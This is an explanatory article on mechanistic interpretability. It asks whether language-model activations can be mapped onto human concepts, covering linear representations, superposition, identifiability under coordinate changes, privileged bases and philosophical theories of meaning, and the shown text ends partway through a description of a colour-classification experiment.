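# Whether the internal representations of neural networks can be mapped onto human concepts

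## What would a global mapping from activations to concepts be?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. It turns every input into lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which human concepts these numbers represent. A concept is a category or property that people can recognise and use. For example, one pattern of numbers might represent "dog" and another "this statement is true". Researchers have found many such matches for single concepts. Whether one set of rules could translate everything inside a network, for every input, is a separate and disputed question.

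### One sentence on its way through a language model

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of text. Given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents a whole item, such as a word, a sentence or an image. Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers for each word and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288, according to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean*. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair".

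Most current language models are transformers, a design in which the vector at each token passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at the token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input or token. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, it is a running total of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. For the sentence about webs, "8" scores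 highest.

To answer "8", the network has to go from webs to a spider and from the spider to its legs, yet neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for it in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a vector that captures how a small change to the activations at a given layer affects the model's tendency to produce that token then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. In the middle layers, "spider" scored high. When they replaced the spider part of the activation with an ant part and left the rest alone, the top answer changed from "8" to "6". Swaps of this kind succeeded in 70% of trials on a set of 50 two-step questions. So something in the activations stands for the spider, at least in the sense that changing it changes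 the answer as a person would expect.

### Neurons, directions and probes

The simplest mapping would give one concept to each neuron (a single position in the vector), but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle trait that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models have many of them. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

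A more promising unit is the direction, a line through the space of all possible activations (activation space). Each neuron corresponds to one direction, and so does every weighted combination of neurons. The dot product of an activation and a direction, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results, measures how far the activation lies along that direction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network. The activation for a pink ball minus the activation for a ball roughly equals the activation for a pink elephant minus the activation for an elephant. Both differences give a direction for "pink".

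Besides using subtraction, researchers can find directions by training a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from activations. A linear probe learns one direction and a threshold, and its success depends heavily on which concept the researcher chooses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first tried linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone", which reached only 62–75% accuracy. Linear probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer.

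A good probe shows that a concept can be read from the activation, but showing that later layers use the concept requires an intervention like the spider swap.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that networks encode concepts as directions, or as low-dimensional linear subspaces, goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In its fullest form it makes every activation a weighted sum:

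h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each φ is the fixed direction of one concept, and each α is that concept's strength for the input at hand. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which each concept has its own vector and the activation is their sum. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with the Matterhorn, where one activation can lie far along the "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" directions at once. The network itself need not be linear. Recognising a peak in a photograph is highly nonlinear, and only the last step, from concept strengths to the activation, consists of scaling and adding.

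Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and the papers did not all mean the same thing by it. A strong version holds that networks represent all their concepts this way, while a weak version holds only that they represent some of them this way. Lee and colleagues object that no result could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test was not one of those covered by the claim. They want researchers to specify one model, one layer, one concept and one distribution of data for each claim, and then state how much error a linear readout may make. That standard is sensible for a single experiment, but a global mapping has to meet it for all the concepts at once and over every input.

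### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and people have far more concepts than that. In superposition, a network encodes more concepts than its space has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

In a simple two-dimensional example, three concepts have vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: "dog" = (1, 0), "car" = (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" = (−0.5, −0.87). If the input contains only a dog, the activation is (1, 0). Reading it along "dog" gives 1, and reading it along "car" or "tree" gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The two negative readings are interference, which means that an absent concept gets a nonzero reading because another concept is present. Here a ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and leaves 1, 0, 0.

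With a dog and a car together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, only the readings for dog and car remain, each at half strength. With all three concepts present, the vectors sum to (0, 0), the same activation as for an empty scene. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks learn such arrangements in training without having them specified. They trained small networks to compress five input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the others. When five equally important properties each appeared in only 5% of inputs, the network gave all five a direction, spaced like the corners of a regular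 pentagon. In larger spaces the overlap can be much closer to zero than −0.5, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two neurons represent two concepts, the concepts' directions can be perpendicular to each other but diagonal to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

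### Four conditions

A global mapping is one rule that assigns concepts to a network's activations for all inputs and contexts. Formally, it is a function F that takes any activation h the network can produce and returns a list of the concepts present and how strongly each is present. If the strong linear hypothesis held, F could be a long table of directions. F could also be nonlinear. For example, Lee and colleagues list studies in which the days of the week lie on a circle, so F could identify the day from an angle. The output could also be a sentence instead of a list, as it is in some existing methods. People place four conditions on such a function, and much of the disagreement is about which of them matter.

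Coverage means that the mapping leaves out nothing the network uses. The word vectors from the spider experiment are a useful test because each belongs to one token, so anyone can read them. Sets of up to about 25 of these vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but variance is a poor measure of what the network uses. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the small part of a concept's representation that word vectors could express changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. Stronger evidence against coverage comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word vectors while the model processed a Spanish passage. Asked about a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote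 fluent Spanish, so it was using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

If concepts overlap in two successive layers, the weights between those layers also contain noise, in the form of connections between unrelated concepts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these connections affect the network's output but bring it no benefit. This leaves open whether a complete account must include them. The three suspect that global analysis of how networks compute may depend on whether researchers can set these connections aside.

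A mapping is unique if no other mapping fits equally well. In the three-vector plane, dog plus car gives the same activation as "tree" at strength −1, so there are two equally good readings. Ruling out negative strengths removes the second, and requiring that only a few concepts be active at a time removes many other alternatives. Sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, rely on the requirement that few concepts be active. Some remaining differences between mappings are harmless, such as the order in which the dictionary lists its concepts. Klindt and colleagues argue that sparse methods can, under stated assumptions, recover the concepts up to reordering, whereas training for classification alone fixes them only up to a linear transformation, which may blend one concept into another. Which differences to ignore is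 partly a choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Stability means that the same rule holds for all inputs and contexts. A stable rule can still map the word "bank" to "river bank" in one context and "financial institution" in another, because the word's activation may differ between them. The mapping is unstable if the rule itself has to change. Word arithmetic, such as "king minus man plus woman gives queen", suggests that a rule can work on some inputs without holding generally. With GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, this arithmetic reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

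Readability means that people understand the concepts and can check the assignment. Klindt and colleagues' workable criterion is that a person can predict how changing the concept would change the input. Readability is necessary because a mapping could otherwise return the activation's own coordinates, with names like "number 1" and "number 2". Such a mapping would omit nothing and apply everywhere, but nobody would learn anything from it.

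### One direction called "dog"

InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads. Suppose a researcher picks one, treats it as a direction and labels it "dog". The label works on a collection of animal photographs. It is also readable, and anyone can check it by looking at the images that score highest.

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one layer and then, in the next, spreads the car information over neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. A high value in one of these neurons can therefore mean a car, so the rule "high means dog" becomes unreliable once the photographs include streets. A direction that combines several neurons might separate dogs from cars. Even then, a fur detector could sort the animal photographs about equally well, so the data would not favour "dog" or "fur" as the label until someone found a furry thing that is not a dog. And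 however good the direction became, it would not identify wheels, grass or the sky, so on its own it would fall far short of coverage.

### One layer, one network, all networks

The conditions are also harder to meet for a whole network than for a single layer, because the same direction can mean different things at different depths. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to middle layers, as if all layers shared one set of coordinates. It produces sensible words near the end of the network but mostly nonsense early on, which is why *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a separate matrix for each layer. A concept may also be represented in more than one place. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. Researchers have found one direction that steers refusal, but other structures across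 several layers may also represent it.

The broadest mapping would hold for all networks. It would first have to translate each network's activations into a common form, because networks such as Llama 3 and GPT-3 have activation vectors of different lengths. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures, including AlexNet and ResNet. They imagined a periodic table of visual features that would hold across models, though they called their evidence anecdotal. If features turn out not to be shared across models, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

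## Does an activation vector have a meaning on its own?

A mapping from activations to concepts takes as input a list of numbers that training only partly determines. A network could use quite different numbers for the same sentence and behave identically if the weights applied to them were adjusted to match. It is therefore unclear how much of a concept can belong to the numbers alone.

### The same scores from different vectors

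Let h be a language model's final vector and U its unembedding, so that the token scores are Uh. Now take any invertible matrix A, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace h with Ah for every input, and replace U with UA⁻¹. The new scores are

(UA⁻¹)(Ah) = U(A⁻¹A)h = Uh

and every prediction stays the same.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens. Let h = (1, 2), and let the rows of U be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products of h with these rows give the scores 1, 2 and −1. Let A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. Replacing h with Ah and U with UA⁻¹ changes h to (4, 2) and the rows to (0.5, −0.5), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1.5), but the scores are still 1, 2 and −1.

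Suppose another input has the activation (2, −1). Its scores are 2, −1 and 3 in both versions. In the first version, this activation is perpendicular to h, so the cosine of the angle between them (the usual measure of similarity between vectors) is 0. In the second version, it becomes (3, −1), and its cosine with (4, 2) is 0.71. A researcher would call the two activations unrelated in the first version and fairly similar in the second, even though both versions produce identical outputs.

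Probes change in the same way as the rows of U. If a probe w reads a concept from h, then wA⁻¹ gives the same reading from Ah. But a vector v that is added to h to strengthen a concept becomes Av. In the first version, (1, 0) could serve both to read a concept and to add it. In the second, the reading direction is (0.5, −0.5) and the vector to add is (2, 0), which point in different directions. So "the direction of a concept" is ambiguous unless one specifies whether it is for reading the concept or adding it.

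### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

The usual evidence that embeddings capture meaning is that related words have similar vectors. Some methods learn these vectors by matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table by the product of two smaller matrices. The table might record, for example, how often each word occurs near each other word. Only the product has to match the table, so we can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix A and the other by the inverse of A, and the fit will be just as good.

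*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves that many different sets of word vectors fit the data equally well. In an embedding with 100 dimensions, one can pick 100 words whose vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and give them any other 100 linearly independent vectors. If one then adjusts the remaining vectors to match, the model fits any dataset exactly as well as before. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that some of these changes affect scores on tests of word embeddings, so one embedding may beat another largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

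Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when this happens in recommender systems. Their model learns a vector for each user and each item from a table of which users chose which items, and training penalizes large values. If the penalty applies to the product of the matrices of user and item vectors, one can multiply any dimension of the item vectors by a number and divide the same dimension of the user vectors by it without changing the penalty or the recommendations. Two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Shrinking the second dimension tenfold raises the cosine to 0.98, and shrinking the first dimension instead lowers it to −0.98.

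"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" shows that, in one version of its model, a permitted choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. In its simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, item similarities varied greatly between reasonable scalings.

The cosines do become unique if the penalty applies to each matrix separately, because the only coordinate changes still allowed are rotations, which preserve angles. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They also suggest comparing the model's predictions instead of its embeddings, since changes of coordinates don't affect the predictions.

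Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Cosine similarity often works in practice, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether it is reliable for a given text encoder. It plausibly works because training does not produce a random A, but then the similarities depend on details of the training procedure as well as on the data.

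### What equal outputs guarantee

The argument so far shows that outputs leave at least the choice of A open. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a mild condition, they do not leave much more open, such as a nonlinear scrambling after which no linear probe would work.

The theorem covers models in which the probability of output y for input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the final vector and g(y) is the row of the unembedding for token y. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form. The theorem also requires a condition called diversity, which means that if the vectors have M dimensions, there are M pairs of outputs (a, b) whose differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent. This takes at least M + 1 possible outputs, a minimum that language models meet because they have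 far more tokens than dimensions.

Suppose that two such models, with equally long vectors, assign the same probabilities to all outputs for all inputs. Then there is a single invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every input x. The proof is short:

1. Divide the probability of output a by that of output b. The normalising constants cancel.
2. Take the logarithm, which gives (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). Because the models agree on all probabilities, this number is the same in both.
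3. Do this for M pairs, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L f(x) = L′ f′(x).
4. By the diversity condition L′ is invertible, so f′(x) = L′⁻¹L f(x). The matrix L′⁻¹L does not depend on x, so it is the same for every input.

The last step favors a global mapping. If a linear probe can read "true" from one model's final vector, a converted probe can read it from the other model's, and the conversion is the same in every context.

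However, the guarantee applies only to the final vector, because outputs constrain the earlier layers much less directly. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much closer to being linearly related than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, but it is a loose test because the four models differ in both their outputs and the length of their vectors.

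### Properties shared by all equivalent models or by none

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. Suppose the final activation vector has three coordinates, but every unembedding row has the same third coordinate. The activation's third coordinate then never affects a probability, so it could hold any function of the input, however nonlinear. In general, two models with equal outputs have to match linearly only in the part of their vectors that affects the probabilities.

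They then asked which linear properties carry over from one model to all others with the same outputs. Their main example is a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?". In some models, a fixed matrix and offset turn the embedding of the text alone into the embedding of the text plus the question, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then predict how the model would answer. If the relevant directions lie in the part that contributes to the scores, either all models with the same outputs have this property or none do.

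In many models, the difference between the unembedding vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the unembedding that affects the scores, these differences are parallel exactly when the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the corresponding quantity for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. This parallelism is therefore a regularity in the model's predictions, and no change of coordinates can remove it. Outside the part that affects the scores, vectors can be parallel in one model but not in an equivalent one.

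Researchers often see parallel steps even when they plot whole vectors, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models over others. They also note that the mathematics doesn't require the strings to be meaningful. The steps between random strings of characters could be parallel too, so finding a linear structure doesn't show that it matches a human concept.

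### Models that are only nearly equal

The theorem requires exactly equal outputs, which separately trained models almost never have, and its conclusion can fail when outputs are only close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, while no linear map relates their final vectors. Minimising the usual training loss amounts to minimising this divergence from the data.

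Their construction rearranges the clusters of activations and their matching unembedding vectors so that different outputs become neighbours. As the unembedding vectors get longer, each model gives its top answer a probability close to 1, so the rearrangement affects only the probabilities of very unlikely outputs. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the linear similarity of the activations stayed near zero.

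Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another, although the networks had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The KL divergence between the two networks' predictions was about 1.1, so the result shows that equally good models can differ in geometry, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions do. In experiments on synthetic data, the vectors were more similar between wider networks.

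A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' scores, including those of very unlikely outputs. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference barely affects the KL divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. When the average squared difference in scores is small enough, the final vectors must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also implies this if no probability falls below some minimum, but the bound is too weak to use because it multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

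They also showed how this can affect concepts. They trained a teacher network on pictures of birds, and linear probes could read attributes such as crest colour from its final vector with 92% accuracy. Student networks then learned to imitate the teacher's outputs. Students that minimised the KL divergence identified the birds slightly better than the teacher (93% against 91%), but probes recovered the attributes from their vectors with only 6% accuracy, where guessing gives 3%. For students that matched the teacher's scores, probe accuracy was 72–75%. The vectors had only ten dimensions, and nobody has shown that the loss is as severe in large language models. Still, when two networks perform equally well, one can lack a concept that probes easily find in the other.

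### What the inside of a network rules out

All of this considers only the network's outputs. Someone who has the weights can also look inside the network, where the architecture allows fewer changes of coordinates.

Normalisation is the main restriction in a transformer's residual stream. Before each layer reads the stream, an operation such as RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to the vector's length. The matrix A from the example doubles the length of (1, 2) but multiplies the length of (2, −1) by only 1.41. Because this factor varies between inputs, no fixed change to the next weights can compensate for it for every input. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so they remain possible. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate the whole residual stream without changing the transformer's function, by also rotating every matrix that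 reads from it or writes to it.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. If these gains have to stay where they are, rotations no longer work either. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the coordinates can be distinguished by their gains, only reorderings and sign flips remain. Coordinate 17 in one copy of a model can then be minus coordinate 203 in another. LayerNorm, an older operation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows reorderings and flipping all the signs together. But an engineer can fold the gains into the neighbouring weights without changing any output, which makes all rotations possible again. The allowed transformations therefore depend partly on which ways of writing down the weights count as the same network.

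Neurons inside an MLP allow the least freedom to change coordinates, because an operation such as ReLU acts on each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) instead. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that such element-wise operations generally reduce the symmetry from rotations to reorderings. With ReLU, one can also double a neuron's input and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Attention heads allow much more freedom. They compare tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and *GradMetaNet* (2025) notes that any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries without changing the dot products if its inverse is applied to the keys.

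| Place | Changes that leave the network's function alone | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Final vector, judged by outputs alone | Any invertible linear map | Scores, readings of converted probes |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible linear map | Products of queries and keys |
| Residual stream, gains folded into the weights | Rotations and reflections | Lengths and angles too |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm gains kept separate | Reorderings and sign flips | Single coordinates, up to sign |
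| ReLU neurons | Reorderings and positive rescaling | Single neurons, up to scale |

### Are the axes special?

A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector's coordinates. Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture or the training gives its axes a special role. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream should not have one, since layers read from it and write to it through matrices that could be adjusted to compensate for a rotation.

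In practice, the axes of a transformer's residual stream are not arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They measured the activations' kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and equals 3 for a normal distribution, the shape expected if the axes are arbitrary. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

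They then ruled out other possible causes of the outliers. The outliers persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that works the same in any rotated coordinates. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss, so rounding errors were not the cause either. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used and not in the stream. The remaining candidate was the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The common optimiser Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the axes differently from other directions.

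In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested whether the Adam optimizer causes a privileged basis. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates rotate along with the coordinates. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in a small model.

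The coordinates in which Adam updates the weights also influence what a network learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had rotated coordinates inside their attention heads. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine how their heads compare tokens differed by 56%. A change of coordinates can't explain this difference, because these matrices are products of query and key weights, and the permitted changes of coordinates leave those products unchanged.

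The dispute over whether researchers should interpret single neurons is therefore partly about two separate claims. The axes of an MLP are special, and those of the residual stream often become special during training. But a special axis can represent more than one concept, as with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The outliers in the residual stream also seem unnecessary, since the model with rotated coordinates performed just as well.

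### Choosing a geometry

If angles depend on the coordinates, one response is to define them in a way that doesn't. Park, Choe and Veitch made a proposal of this kind in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They start from pairs of concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its gender, since "king" can become "queen" or the French "roi". They want such concepts to be perpendicular, and call a dot product that makes them so a causal inner product. Assuming that such concepts are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, they arrive at a formula for unembedding differences u and v:

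⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

Here C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which measures how their coordinates vary together across all tokens. When A changes the rows, it also changes C, and the two effects cancel. The formula also reconnects reading with writing, because if u is the vector used to read a concept from an activation, C⁻¹u is the vector to add to the activation to write that concept.

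For two activations h and k, the matching product hᵀCk is the covariance of their token scores. In the three-token example, one activation has the scores 1, 2 and −1, and the other has 2, −1 and 3. The cosine under this geometry is the correlation between the two lists, which is −0.89 in both versions of the model. This is more sensible than 0 or 0.71, because the tokens with higher scores under one activation mostly have lower scores under the other.

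The proposal still leaves more than one possible geometry. C gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the". Weighting tokens by how often they occur would be just as independent of coordinates but would give different angles. The assumption about independent concepts is also doubtful for an actual vocabulary, where some languages, for example, have many more tokens than others. And because the formula relies on the unembedding, we can learn little from it about the middle layers, where much of the interesting computation happens.

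### Which facts survive

Some facts about activations hold under every invertible linear change of coordinates. An activation halfway between two others stays halfway between them, parallel steps stay parallel, and a set of activations that fills a plane still fills a plane. The best linear probe for a concept is just as accurate, although training with a penalty on large weights may no longer find it. Adding a vector to an activation has the same effect on the outputs if one converts the vector too.

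A change of basis can alter a vector's individual coordinates, as well as lengths, angles, nearest neighbours and the main axes of variation that researchers often plot. Normalisation makes lengths and angles well defined again in the residual stream of a given network, but the angle between two vectors may still differ before and after the gains are applied. Anyone claiming that two concepts are "almost perpendicular" therefore needs to state where in the network they measured the angle and how.

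None of this prevents a global mapping for one trained network. Its weights are fixed, so its coordinates are too. If F maps the original activations to concepts, F(A⁻¹h) does the same for the changed activations h. A temperature of 20 is mild in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit, so interpreting it requires knowing the scale. Interpreting an activation similarly requires knowing the weights that act on it and the network's other activations. A table of concept directions for one model would be useless for a rotated copy until someone worked out the rotation.

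## Can the relations among representations fix what they mean?

The numbers in an activation depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but many relations between activations do not. It is therefore natural to look for meaning in the relations. On this view, an activation represents "dog" because of how it relates to the activations for "cat", "bark" and "chair", whatever its coordinates. Linguists and philosophers worked on this idea decades before large language models existed, and they raised most of the objections to it.

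The debate relies on a distinction between vehicles and contents. A vehicle is something inside the network, such as an activation or a direction, and its content is what it represents, such as dogs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers, who often use "feature" for both. A theory of content has to explain why a vehicle has one content rather than another, for example why a direction represents cats rather than cat-shaped things.

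### From word contexts to conceptual roles

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed the distributional hypothesis, that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. Suppose someone counts how often three words occur near "feed", "fur" and "sit", and gets (8, 6, 1) for "dog", (7, 7, 1) for "cat" and (0, 0, 9) for "chair". The cosine similarity is 0.99 between "dog" and "cat" and 0.10 between "dog" and "chair". A reader who knew none of these words could conclude that "dog" is closer in meaning to "cat" than to "chair". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models learn in a similar way.

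The distributional hypothesis concerns evidence about meaning. Conceptual role semantics makes the stronger claim that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, especially in reasoning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or larger than a house, so no physical trait defines it. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people immediately understood that they could buy stamps with them, because the change in "payment" carried over to "postage stamp".

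On this view, a language model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters for delivery has acquired part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't tell which meanings a model has from its architecture, training data or objective, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another.

The octopus test, a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), supports the opposite view. A very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It may use the word "coconut" correctly, but it could not pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only part of the concept. They regard reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as an optional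 part of meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet people understand both. People also had a concept of water long before they knew it was H₂O.

Relations may be enough to fix the meaning of some words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the inferences people draw with "and" and "or" capture the whole meaning of these words. The meaning of "dog" is harder to explain this way, because a theory of its content should also explain why it applies to dogs.

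### Positions in a state space

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the relational view a geometric form. In his state-space semantics, a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, and concepts are similar in meaning if their positions are close. He illustrated this with a three-dimensional space of faces, in which one dimension might be the width of the nose, though he thought people use at least twenty. The theory seems to avoid the old problem of deciding when two people mean exactly the same thing, because their concepts only have to be close.

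The philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate an objection that they had first raised in 1992:

1. To say that two people's concepts are close, one has to place both concepts in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. A face at 0.8 on "nose width" is not close to a face at 0.8 on "body weight".
3. The theory therefore needs an account of when two dimensions have the same meaning, which is the problem it was supposed to avoid.

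One possible answer is that the dimensions get their meaning from the world, so that a dimension represents redness because red things activate it. Fodor and Lepore do not object to this, but they ask why the same explanation should not work for "dog". If it did, the position of "dog" in the space would not be needed to explain its meaning.

Differences in background knowledge, which philosophers call collateral information, also make it hard to say when two people share a concept. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that one also believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of. The person who knows of Guadalajara has an extra dimension in their space, nearness to that city. People can also give different weights to the same dimension. The geometry doesn't specify how many such differences two people can have and still share a concept.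 If none are allowed, every new fact a language model learns could change the meaning of all its activations.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning, even if someone could measure the similarity. A deathbed coma is similar to death, but a man in one is not dead, and someone who wants a diamond usually doesn't want an imitation. A mapping that assigned only roughly the right concepts to activations would contain mistakes of this kind.

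### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. For each network, they computed the distance between every pair of activations, then correlated the two lists of distances. Rotating a space or stretching it evenly doesn't change the correlation, and the two networks can have different numbers of neurons. Researchers now use related measures to compare much larger networks.

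The experiment used 627 colour samples, each with a spectrophotometer's readings of its light at different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the inputs in four ways, as if the networks belonged to species with different senses:

- The "real" encoding gave the network twelve readings as decimal numbers.
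- The "binary" encoding wrote the same readings as 96 zeros and ones.
- The "gaussian" encoding turned each reading into a bump of activity over five input units.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the three digits of the sample's place in a list that was sorted by colour.

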